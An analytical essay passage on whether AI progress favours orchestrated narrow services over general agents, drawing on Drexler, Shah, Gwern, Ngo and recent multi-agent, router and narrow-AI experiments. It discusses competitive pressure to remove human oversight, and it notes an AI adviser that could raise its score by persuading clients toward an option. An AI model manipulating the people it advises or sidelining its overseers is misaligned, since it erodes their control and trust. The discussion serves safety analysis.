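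Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) explains why the company did not use a fixed sequence of steps for a product that answers research questions. People change direction during research as they discover things, so it is very hard to predict which steps they will need. Instead, a single lead agent analyses the question, chooses a strategy and creates subagents to investigate different parts at the same time. It then combines their findings and judges whether they are enough. If not, it can change the strategy or create more subagents.

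The lead agent was Claude Opus 4 and the subagents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, this team did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 working alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

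Much of this gain may come from using more computation, which Anthropic measures in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Its single agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a separate test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Kim and colleagues kept token budgets equal and found a much smaller gain in web research, although they used different questions and models.

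Coordination was difficult even for a capable general model. Early versions created as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the computer chip shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then told the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. It also added rules to the prompt about how much effort to use, such as one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for finding a simple fact, whereas complex research might need more than ten subagents.

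These rules are heuristics that people worked out in advance, and they reduce how much the lead agent has to plan. Ordinary code saves the system's progress at regular points and retries failed operations, and a separate agent always adds the citations at the end. But no rule specifies how to divide a question that nobody has asked before, so the general model still has to do that.

Anthropic's subagents are general models too, so its system offers little evidence about coordinating narrow ones. Biomni, a biomedical research system that a group at Stanford presented in mid-2025, is closer to the services model because many of its parts are narrow. A general language model decides which of its 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases to use, and when. NovelSeek, a multi-agent system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, develops training methods and network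 designs for particular scientific tasks, so it is an early system similar to Drexler's service for making services.

In each of these cases, developers already had a general model and could make it a coordinator largely by writing instructions. Their choice shows that using a general model is convenient, but not that a narrower system couldn't do the job. A narrower coordinator would still have to respond to discoveries its developers had not foreseen, which is why Anthropic rejected a fixed path.

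### Whether orchestration supports the services model

This arrangement, in which one model directs others, is usually called orchestration. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) says he anticipated it in his 2019 report. He now expects large models to specialise in understanding requests, tracking context and high-level reasoning, while smaller models handle most of the detailed work, so that "generality itself becomes a specialty". He compares the large model to an aircraft manufacturer coordinating many specialised suppliers. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later review of his essays, he writes that orchestration has become central to AI development and fits the logic he had described.

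Drexler has a good claim to have foreseen the general shape of these systems. Another assessment, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, credits him with expecting millions of AIs instead of one huge system that acts as a unit. It also excuses him for leaving out foundation models, since his report appeared about a month before GPT-2, an early large language model. Drexler says he had no idea how strong and general such models could become. That generality allows a language model to coordinate the other systems.

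Orchestration also fits Drexler's argument about goals. Anthropic's research system stops once it has answered a question, and the lead agent keeps its plan only until then. But orchestration is evidence against the further hope that combining the parts needs no general search, since Drexler himself describes high-level reasoning as the coordinator's speciality.

Drexler suggests limiting the coordinator by filtering its training data and letting it consult outside sources only where necessary, since it has to ask the right questions but does not need to know the answers. It could then send a question about poisons to a chemistry service without learning much chemistry. This would restrict its knowledge far more than its planning, because in an unfamiliar case it can only tell which questions are worth asking by working out what it would do with the answers. Drexler also warns that a model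 specialised in orchestration could direct enormous AI resources while having minimal capabilities of its own, so limiting a coordinator's knowledge would not necessarily make it harmless.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler recommends separating the coordinator's jobs. Competing models draft plans, and people choose among them with help from AI advisers that point out problems. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets, and monitoring the results leads to revised plans. Drexler says that every role, including planning, could involve superintelligent abilities. People examine each plan before anything acts on it, which is the step Dai's hurried builder left out. The models that draft the plans must still be able to plan any project people bring them.

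Coordination therefore needs no general search when fixed code, lookup or a stored plan can handle the work. New tasks have to be planned, and in the systems described here a general model does the planning. To keep general search out of the machines, developers would have to leave that planning to a person, who would then have to keep up with the services.

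## What it costs to have people switch between models

If a person chooses each model and passes its results to the next one, no machine has to plan the whole job. That makes a person the safest coordinator. But the fourth premise also requires services to compete with a unified agent on price, speed and quality, and using a person to coordinate them can make all three worse.

Suppose a city engineer coordinates the bridge project by switching between models herself. She gives the riverbed readings to a survey model, reads its report and copies the depths into a structural model, which sits idle until she has finished. She leaves out the report's warning that the readings near the east bank are unreliable, so the structural model treats every depth as equally reliable. She then sends a hard question about the foundations to a fast model, not knowing that a slower one would do better, and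 gets a poor answer.

She could learn what each model is good at, but that knowledge soon goes out of date. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company generally keeps a model in ChatGPT for only 90 days after releasing its successor. It removed GPT-5.1 in March 2026 and GPT-5.2 in June.

A person also limits the form that results can take. Two services could exchange numerical codes, as Drexler suggested to Shah, but the engineer can only check what she can read. Ngo expected such limits to make a system very uncompetitive, because people are not clever enough to know which internal representations work best. This is probably too sweeping, since readable results make a service easier to debug and build on, and software can help people understand complicated outputs. But those advantages may not make up for the time a person takes.

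### A job with fifty hand-offs

A hypothetical job has 200 machine steps of 6 seconds each, or 20 minutes of machine time. At 50 points, a person spends 2 minutes reading a result, choosing the next model and passing the result on, which adds 100 minutes. The job therefore takes 120 minutes, compared with 20 if an automatic coordinator did the same work in almost no time.

| Speed of the machines | Time with the person | Time without | Ratio |
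|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 120 minutes | 20 minutes | 6 |
| 10 times faster | 102 minutes | 2 minutes | 51 |
| 100 times faster | 100.2 minutes | 0.2 minutes | 501 |

If the machines become *s* times faster, the ratio is 1 + 5*s*. The relative penalty grows because the person still takes as long as before while everything else speeds up. However fast the machines become, the job takes at least 100 minutes.

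Working on several jobs at once would not help much. Each job needs 100 minutes of the person's attention, so one person can complete at most 4.8 in an eight-hour day, however fast the machines are. A fully automatic system with machines ten times faster than now could complete 240.

A delay of 100 minutes is trivial for a bridge that takes three years to build, but serious for a laboratory that has to see the result of one experiment before it can design the next.

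Hand-offs also affect quality. If the person loses an important detail in 1% of hand-offs, and these slips are independent, the chance of completing 50 hand-offs without a slip is 0.99^50, or about 61%. But a person who reads every result may also catch the models' mistakes, so including them improves the work only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

### The case for removing the person

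*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent writer Gwern, argues that competition will push people out of such arrangements. The essay responds to proposals like Karnofsky's tool AI, in which a program recommends and a person acts. Its economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can never make the system more than twice as fast. A rival system without the person doesn't have this limit, and it may outcompete the first even if its software is worse in other respects.

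Gwern makes the same point about errors with "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later, the players left most of the game to the programs but still won games by choosing well among the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The players' contribution shrank to preparing openings before the game.

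Chess is unusually well suited to automation because the rules fix the goal and every game ends with a clear result. The engineer's city has to decide how much it would pay for a more beautiful bridge, and a program cannot settle this by calculating further ahead. But most of the 50 hand-offs in the invented job only require choosing which model to use and what to tell it, and a machine could overtake people at this much as it did at chess.

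A company can also pay people to approve a system's work and get little checking in return. Gwern argues that people lose their skills as they come to rely on a system, like drivers who follow satellite navigation, and end up causing more errors than they correct. He also cites signs that operational pressure was leading the people who oversaw American military drones to rubber-stamp decisions.

Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose its actions can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and when to consult outside sources. It can also behave exactly like a tool by taking no action except answering, so in principle it should never do worse. Gwern defines "action" very broadly, to include even a network's choice of which part of its input to process more closely. A system can make all these choices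 while translating one page, without having any goal that lasts beyond that task. The argument is therefore a much stronger reason to expect systems that control their own work than to expect systems with long-term goals.

Ngo applied the economic argument to the top of an organisation. In his example, a chief executive gets strategic advice from one AI system and has another carry it out. Once she can no longer improve on either the advice or its implementation, the company has no reason to keep her. He expected the two systems to then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other ways AI might cause a catastrophe.

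The shareholders could replace the chief executive with a system without giving that system an unbounded goal. For example, it could propose a budget each year and then stop. The shareholders would need a further reason to give it an unbounded goal, such as not wanting to write new instructions every year.

### Guiding the work from outside

Drexler distinguishes three ways for people to be involved in research on AI technology. They participate when they act within the research cycle, which can delay it. They guide the research when they set its objectives and assess its results, and they monitor it when they watch what it uses and produces so that they can intervene. Guidance and monitoring can take place outside the cycle, so he argues that developers can drop participation to gain speed without giving up safety.

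In the invented job, a person who only set the objective and assessed the final result would need two hand-offs instead of 50. The job would take 24 minutes, 1.2 times as long as without the person. With machines ten times faster, it would take 6 minutes, which is three times as long as without the person, instead of 51 times. Monitoring would add no delay unless someone found a problem.

This answers much of the objection about speed. However, Drexler makes the argument only for basic research, such as work on algorithms and training methods, because its products need not affect the outside world directly. He leaves out the many applications he expects to require extensive human involvement. Monitoring also becomes harder as the work speeds up. If a job takes two minutes, a person has less than two minutes to notice a mistake and stop it, so monitoring would have to rely heavily on AI, as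 Drexler suggests elsewhere in his report.

The larger problem for the services argument is that something else must now make the other 48 choices. Fixed code can make them in a familiar job, but a new job needs a coordinator that can plan. When people step back to giving only guidance, they still control the objective, but they no longer do the switching between models that kept general search out of the machines.

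High-level strategy is different because it involves few decisions, and those are worth human time. Drexler expects that people will rarely need an entirely new strategy faster than they can think of one, especially if good advice has already helped them prepare. He argues that as AI systems take over higher-level decisions, the risks grow and the benefits shrink. He therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them.

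That exception covers Ngo's chief executive, whose board can dismiss her. The board may decide to keep its own authority but see no reason to pay for hers. The same could happen at each level below the top, so Drexler's argument is a much stronger reason to expect the people who set an organisation's aims to keep their roles than to expect everyone who passes work between systems to do so.

A chief executive who cannot improve on the advice may still have something to contribute. Drexler suggests that AI advisers should offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks, none better than another in every respect. The choice between a cheap bridge and a quiet one, for example, depends on what people want. He adds that developers should score an adviser on how well each option would work if the client chose it, because an adviser scored on the final outcome can raise its score by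 persuading the client to choose a particular option. But he warns that competition may favour advisers that are appealing, as it already favours news stories that attract attention whether or not they are true.

### The temptation to delegate

One forum writer who finds Drexler's model mostly convincing tried to work out how long people would resist delegating. He imagined founding a pizza company. With a few hundred employees, he could control every policy, but this would take most of his attention. With thousands, he would have to let employees balance aims such as taste and health. To own businesses in many industries, he would stop managing and become an investor, rewarding companies for long-term profit without checking closely how they pursued it. At each stage, he would save attention by giving others a broader goal.

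An AI developer faces a similar temptation, because human supervision is expensive and broad instructions are easy to write. He took the comparison as weak evidence that people would put off the riskiest delegation until after AI systems had become superhuman. If the leading developers acted fairly responsibly, he expected human-level services to arrive a few months to ten years before equally capable agents with broad goals. He saw advanced chess as evidence that services are a temporary stage, though one that could give people more time.

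He also pointed out that work too fast for people does not require broad goals. A trading firm can do all the learning and make all the strategic decisions, with people taking part, before it switches a program on. The program can then react to patterns in prices without any goal beyond producing the next number. Developers can improve it separately and release a new version later. This removes people from the fast part of the work while keeping the program bounded, although it suits trading better than a project where each step depends on the result of the last.

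### OpenAI's automatic router

OpenAI took the choice of model away from ChatGPT users and later gave it back. Before August 2025, users picked from a menu of models. GPT-5 replaced most of that choice with a router, a program that decides which model answers each message. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI trained the router partly on records of when users switched models.

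OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) explained that users would no longer need to choose the "right" model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, most users do not know that the models have different abilities, and many who do cannot tell which one suits a question. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said soon after the launch that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. These figures suggest that people had often left a more capable model unused, though they do not show how often the added use produced better answers.

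The GPT-5 launch went badly. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists a malfunctioning switcher among the problems. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported on the reaction but suggested that routers might still be the future of AI. But the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, found that the biggest complaint was the sudden loss of GPT-4o, an older model that had been the default for most users. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back and let people choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". Altman still expected most users to want the automatic setting.

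OpenAI then withdrew the router in stages. In December 2025, it stopped automatically switching users on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan, to a reasoning model. OpenAI said this would "maximize choice", and users could still select reasoning manually. The Decoder, drawing on a report in *Wired*, gave two further reasons. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced daily users because reasoning could take minutes. The router also cost OpenAI money by sending more questions to expensive models. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* emphasizes cost.

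OpenAI moved automatic switching into a settings menu for the Plus plan and the more expensive Pro plan in March 2026, then retired it in September. It kept the ability to switch models automatically for safety, which it had begun testing a year earlier in conversations on sensitive and emotional topics. These safety switches apply to single messages.

This history counts against the idea that competition always removes human choice. OpenAI had automated a decision that many users made poorly, but it reversed course when the automation used more computing and made people wait. In the invented job, by contrast, the person causes the delay, and directing 50 hand-offs takes far more effort than choosing a setting once for a whole conversation.

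But the reversal is weak evidence about narrow services, since the router chose between two general models. The remaining choice has also become simpler. OpenAI said at the launch it planned to combine the abilities of its fast and reasoning models in one model, and by June 2026 the menu offered levels such as "Instant", "Medium" and "High". Since October 2026, ordinary chats on the Plus and Pro plans have run on a single model, GPT-6 Sol, at most of these levels. People now mainly choose how much effort the model puts in, which requires less knowledge than choosing among specialists.

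### Permission in advance

In longer jobs, people have become less involved in the individual steps. ChatGPT Work, an agent that OpenAI introduced in July 2026, researches a question, uses connected apps and produces finished documents or websites. The user can follow its progress, change its direction and approve important actions. Since October, the company's GPT-6 Pro model has been able to split a task among several agents at once, and users can review each agent's work after it finishes.

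OpenAI also lets users choose in advance whether ChatGPT asks every time it uses a connected app, only before making changes, or only before important changes. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 70% of people who used its health feature already let ChatGPT consult their connected health data without asking each time. OpenAI made the user's general permission setting the default for new health connections. Unless the user has changed that setting, ChatGPT can use the data when relevant but must ask before a sensitive action, such as emailing a training plan to a friend.

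The figure measures permission to use data, and people who connect their health records to ChatGPT probably trust it more than most, so we can't use it to estimate how often workers approve or interrupt an agent's steps. It does show that many people will give up repeated approvals, even for private information, if the requests become a nuisance and the action seems harmless.

Fewer requests can also make the remaining ones more useful, because people can give each one more attention. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it added automatic monitoring for cases where an agent might have misread its instructions. The monitor can pause the conversation until the user has reviewed it. This is a practical version of Drexler's monitoring in which software determines when a person should step in.

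Later that month, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and continue working between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs, defines what it may do on its own, and reviews the results. The user still sets the objective and the limits, as Drexler recommends, but a general model now chooses the steps, and the work can continue beyond a single answer.

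## Whether one general model outperforms many specialised ones

If a program passes work between specialised models, it avoids the delays and mistakes of switching between them by hand. The city in the bridge example could then compare the specialised services with a single general model on how well each does the work and what each costs to train and run.

Arguments about this often confuse how a system is built with how many tasks it does. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of a self-driving car with cameras, radar and laser sensors. Its makers can train a separate network for each sensor and combine the predictions, or they can train one network on all the signals at once. The second approach is an example of end-to-end training, in which a whole system is trained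 on the final result without people fixing its internal steps. The single network is still specialised, because it only detects objects. In Anthropic's research system, by contrast, people designed the structure, but every model in it is general. So evidence that end-to-end training works better does not necessarily show that general models outperform specialised ones.

### Shah's moving boundary

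In 2019, Rohin Shah concluded from recent AI research that an end-to-end system works better than a structured one wherever developers can train it. End-to-end systems had come to perform better in computer vision and language processing, and the same seemed to be happening in robotics. He agreed with Drexler that services would come first, because structured systems need less computing power. But he expected a monolithic agent to outperform services at most tasks once someone could build one.

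Two years later, Shah made the claim more precise. For each task, an end-to-end system beats a structured one above some level of data, computing power and model size, and that level is higher for harder tasks. Below it, the structured system usually does better. As resources grow, end-to-end systems replace structured ones on one task after another, while people use structured systems for new tasks that had been too hard before. Shah expected this to continue until AI reached human level or slightly above it, and he made no prediction beyond that point.

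The invented scores below show how such a boundary would move. The easier task is reading a soil report and the harder one is planning a bridge's foundations. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 2 points to a structured system's score and 10 points to an end-to-end system's score, but the end-to-end system starts lower.

| Computing power | Soil report, structured | Soil report, end-to-end | Foundations, structured | Foundations, end-to-end |
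|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 60 | 44 | 40 | 8 |
| 100 times | 64 | 64 | 44 | 28 |
| 1,000 times | 66 | 74 | 46 | 38 |
| 10,000 times | 68 | 84 | 48 | 48 |
| 100,000 times | 70 | 94 | 50 | 58 |

With 1,000 times the starting power, the end-to-end system reads the report better than the structured system but plans foundations worse. With 100,000 times, it does both better.

If Shah is right, structured services can compete only on the hardest tasks of the moment, and only for a while. Those tasks also tend to have the fewest precedents, so services would compete best where a coordinator most needs general search.

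Shah limited the claim to cases like those in the training data. He expected structured systems to handle unfamiliar cases better, which might matter more to a city with an unusual river than a high average score on ordinary cases. He based the claim on past results and intuition, and didn't specify the level of resources needed for any particular task. This makes the claim hard to refute, because someone can attribute any win by a structured system to insufficient resources.

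### Composing focused skills

According to Shah, Drexler wrote parts of the 2019 report in response to people who kept raising this objection. Drexler argued that a single opaque agent would have to do the same jobs internally as a set of services, and that developers would also have to integrate the machinery into one agent that could modify itself. He considered this agent's apparent simplicity an illusion. He saw no compelling value in building one, since services could do the same tasks and give people more ways to inspect and control the work.

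Drexler also doubted that developers could train broad ability end to end, as they train a translator. A translator turns one kind of input into one kind of output, while the bridge project has to turn soil readings into foundations, traffic counts into lanes, and a client's sketches into drawings. He expected developers to train focused skills and combine them, because each skill would be easier to train and the combination would be more robust. A service that reads soil reports could also work on tunnels and housing, and would bring to each project whatever its developers had taught it about acceptable behaviour.

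Drexler did not object to end-to-end training within a service, or to training services jointly if they often work together. One reader of his exchange with Shah took this further, suggesting that a keyboard's auto-correct, a text classifier and a translator could all draw on one language model and send their errors back to it, which would improve the model for all of them. Shah agreed that such mixtures were possible, though opacity remained his main worry.

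Richard Ngo's objection to requiring modules that people can understand, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, applies here too. Even on the relatively simple tasks of 2019, learned representations were beating human-designed ones. Yet Drexler's model needed each service to do a specific, known task. Ngo pointed out that without this requirement, every lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways. He added that humans use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services needed similar faculties, unifying them in one system would be more efficient, especially if that system could learn new tasks without retraining.

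### What foundation models changed

Drexler's doubt about training broad ability was reasonable when most trained systems did one thing. Language models then showed that training on a single task can teach a model many others. To predict the next word in a legal brief, a recipe or a physics textbook, a model has to learn something about law, cooking and physics, without anyone designing a separate score for each subject.

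In 2023, Drexler acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but one general technology had turned out to translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He wrote that this undercut his argument about complexity "significantly (but not decisively)", because it showed that a single system could contain such a broad range of functions. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had assumed, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable.

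Matthew Barnett, a researcher who reassessed the report that year, thought it left out crucial details by neglecting foundation models. Readers could conclude that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy, starting with the tasks that needed the least computing power. This approach makes sense when training is cheap but is extremely wasteful when training is expensive.

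He gave a hypothetical example in which training a model from scratch costs $1 trillion for each task. Developers could instead spend $999 billion on one general model and $1 billion adapting it to each task. The two methods cost the same for a single task, but for 100 tasks, separate training costs $100 trillion and the general model costs about $1.1 trillion. The saving is larger than in the earlier invented example, where separate services needed 5.5 times the training budget to match a single system. In both examples, the general model is cheaper because developers pay for the shared ability once.

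Barnett concluded that automation could come in one big lump, contrary to what Robin Hanson had expected, and that only a few firms would be able to afford the base models. But Barnett still expected AI systems to specialise, because a general model costs more to run. After adapting a model to a task, a developer would compress it as far as the task allowed. A system that did a chief executive's job might benefit from being as general as possible, but a translation system could probably manage with much less generality.

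Drexler made the same point, writing that "generality facilitates specialization". Developers adapt general models with further training and instructions, and the adapted models work better, cost less and are more reliable for their tasks. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer.

This defence supports the view of services as products with bounded jobs, but it gives much weaker support to the hope that services need no general search. A general model instructed to read invoices still has all its other abilities. To get a narrow model, a developer would have to train one on narrow data or shrink a general one until it could do little besides read invoices.

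### Whether narrow data is enough

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried both methods. They cite Drexler's report among their reasons for wanting narrow systems, which might be safer and cheaper. But they observed that the most competent systems in any field were usually general, and that developers typically made specialised models by adapting general ones.

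Their first experiment used an artificial task. Each example was a string of 68 binary digits. The first four digits were switches, each standing for a group of four particular digits among the other 64. If one switch was on, the network had to work out whether its group contained an odd or an even number of ones. If all four were on, the network had to do this for all 16 digits together. The network was not given the list of which digits belonged to which switch.

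When the training data included the four small tasks as well as the large one, 27 of 40 networks learned the large task within two billion examples. Most of the successful ones needed fewer than 200 million. When the data contained only the large task, none of the 40 networks learned it within two billion examples.

The number of possible combinations helps explain the difference. There are 635,376 ways to choose four digits out of 64, but about 489 trillion ways to choose 16, and even 15 of the 16 correct digits predict the answer no better than a coin toss. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks first learned the four small tasks and then combined the results, so they never had to find all 16 digits at once. Networks with two internal layers, which could do this in two stages, learned much faster than networks with one.

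The researchers call the task fairly contrived and do not know whether real tasks show effects this strong. They point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The training that worked was only slightly broad, since every extra task was a component of the target task. The result is evidence that a service for designing foundations may have to practise on simpler soil problems first, but not that it would benefit from learning unrelated subjects.

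### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

A developer who needs broad training can still try to remove unwanted skills afterwards, which would be easy if each skill had its own part of the network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of the digit tasks, then deleted neurons that contributed little to one family. They deleted as many as they could while still being able to restore that family's performance with a little more training. In many networks, this training also restored some performance on the other family, because the two had shared neurons. The amount of overlap varied between networks.

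The researchers had more success when they first trained the network further on the wanted task, with a penalty that pushed whole groups of connections towards zero. They could then delete more neurons, and the unwanted skill did not return.

They also tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about one billion parameters, into a small Python specialist. Deleting parts of the model and then retraining it on Python took much less data than training a new model of the same size, and less than distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate a larger one. Starting from a general model was therefore the more efficient way to get a narrow one. But deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python, so the researchers found no distinct set of Python neurons to keep.

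They did not test what else the reduced models could still do. A reduced model that is good at Python could retain other skills, including whatever ability to plan it started with. A developer who wants to sell a service without general search would have to check for that separately, because neither the service's price nor its Python score would show it.

### Programming contests and the Mathematical Olympiad

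*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a system that people had carefully adapted to one kind of contest with a later model that needed no such adaptation. OpenAI built the adapted system, o1-ioi, by training o1, a general reasoning model, further on programming problems and adding a procedure for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students.

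The procedure split each problem into the subtasks that the judges scored separately, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. The system ran these programs on invented test cases, grouped those with identical outputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs for the whole problem. OpenAI's later model, o3, received the whole problem and wrote about 1,000 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation.

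OpenAI also tested the models on simulated contests from Codeforces, a programming website that rates its competitors.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that failed the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

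At the Olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600. It would have scored 156 if it had submitted 50 of its programs at random, so the procedure for selecting them clearly helped. Later, on the same problems, o3 scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

The o3 model had learned to do some of the testing that o1-ioi left to a procedure written by people. When it was hard to tell whether a fast program was correct, o3 often wrote a slow but simple one and compared their answers, a check nobody had built into the system. The result fits Shah's claim, since human design improved the weaker model and a stronger one then did better without it. It also bears on search, because o3 gained its advantage partly by learning to test its own candidate programs.

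However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of structure. OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1, and the version that took the Olympiad test was also trained on more recent data. The experiment also does not show whether the old procedure would have raised o3's score further. Both systems came from general language models, so the experiment compares ways of using such models rather than a generalist with a true specialist.

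Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used a similar method with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters anyone can download. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked them and spread the submissions across the groups. The model reached gold medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems, which no openly available model had done before. Other companies had claimed gold with private models, often without disclosing their methods. A well-designed procedure can therefore make up for some of the difference between a weaker model and a stronger one.

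Google DeepMind's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad changed in a similar way within a year. In 2024, it used two specialised systems, AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry and AlphaProof for the other problems. People first translated the problems into formal languages. Together the systems solved four of the six problems, taking up to three days on some, and scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. In 2025, a version of Google's general model Gemini read the problems in English, solved five within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours per session, and scored 35, enough for gold.

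Google DeepMind had trained the Gemini version on mathematical solutions and given it general hints about Olympiad problems, so it was not an ordinary general model. It did better than the more structured earlier system, but its work was harder to verify. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a simple program can check every step, whereas human experts had to grade Gemini's written arguments.

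### How structure moves into models and back

A few contests are not enough to establish how often general models absorb the structure people build around weaker ones. Schiestle and Imbrie collected other examples from the past decade. They define a "compound system" as a set of separate components that includes at least one model, and argue that lessons from such systems often lead to better models.

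AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, combined both jobs in a single network and learned without human games. After 72 hours of training, it beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. It still used separate, hand-written code to look ahead, and it was as specialised in Go as AlphaGo.

Similarly, people found that language models often gave better answers if the prompt asked them to reason in steps. OpenAI then trained o1 to do this by default, so the prompt no longer had to ask for it. Systems that consult documents usually have one component that finds relevant passages and another that writes the answer. Researchers at Ant Group built a single model, OneGen, that did both jobs and performed competitively, though there was no evidence yet that many developers had adopted it.

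Schiestle and Imbrie also found that stronger models can lead developers to add structure. Developers began to build systems that look up documents because language models had become able to use any information in the prompt. So each stronger model makes some existing structure unnecessary and makes new structure worthwhile, as we would expect from Shah's claim. However, they chose these cases to illustrate the pattern and did not count how often it fails.

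The examples also suggest a limit to the claim. Splitting a programming problem into subtasks helped because the model could not handle the whole problem well, and a better model removed the need. A component that looks up this morning's water level instead supplies information the model could not have learned in training. Compound systems are also easier to update without retraining. Even the strongest bridge-planning model would still consult a water gauge, a price list and a program that checks the load calculations. However narrow those components are, the model still does the planning.

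### Where specialists remain competitive

Predicting protein structure is one of the best cases for a specialised model. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs presented in 2024, predicts how proteins fold and how they fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. Its output is a set of atomic positions, so knowledge of unrelated subjects such as history would add little. Yet AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than many older programs that each dealt with only one kind of combination, which shows that a broader model can do better than narrower ones, at least within molecular biology. General and specialised models do not always compete, because a general language model can call on a program like AlphaFold 3 when it needs one, as Biomni's coordinator does with its specialised tools.

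El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, consider a statistical reason to expect generalists to outperform specialists. Stein's paradox concerns estimates of three or more unrelated quantities, such as the depth of a river, the price of wheat and the height of a church. A method that adjusts all the estimates together has a lower total expected error than estimating each quantity from its own data, whatever the true values are. If there are ten quantities and the expected squared error of each separate estimate is 1, the total is 10. The standard joint method always has a total below 10, and in the most favourable case it is 2.

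The guarantee covers the total, so the estimate of the river's depth can get worse while the others improve. A client who only needs the depth may still prefer a specialist. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also object that the result does not account for how much computation is needed, which may be much more for the general method. They add that it assumes all the data is safe to learn from, whereas combining data from many sources makes it easier for someone to insert false or malicious examples.

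Their own case for specialisation draws on engineering and economics. Engineers can thoroughly test a component that has one well-defined job, then replace it without rebuilding everything else. For example, the program SHA-256 only computes a short fingerprint of any file, so experts have been able to study it for decades, and much modern software relies on it. The economic argument is David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which says that a less capable producer can still be useful to one that is better at everything. Similarly, a small model could sort invoices so that a large one has more time for design.

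These are arguments and analogies, not experiments. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also define a specialised system as one that offers outsiders only a few services, however complex it is inside. A large company can be specialised in this sense, and so could a service that uses very general planning to deliver one product. Their case therefore supports Drexler's bounded services, but not the further claim that those services need no general search.

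### The price of small models

Belcak and colleagues (2025) make the most direct economic case for small models in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. They define a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Developers can also adapt a small model with a few hours of GPU time, so they can add or correct a behaviour overnight.

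Belcak and colleagues' main observation is that agents use very little of what a large model can do. An agent may send the same kind of request thousands of times, such as a request to extract a date from an email, and the answer must follow a strict format that other software can read. A small model trained only on this format may be more reliable than a large one trained on many. They recommend recording an agent's requests, sorting them into recurring types, and training a small model on each. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough.

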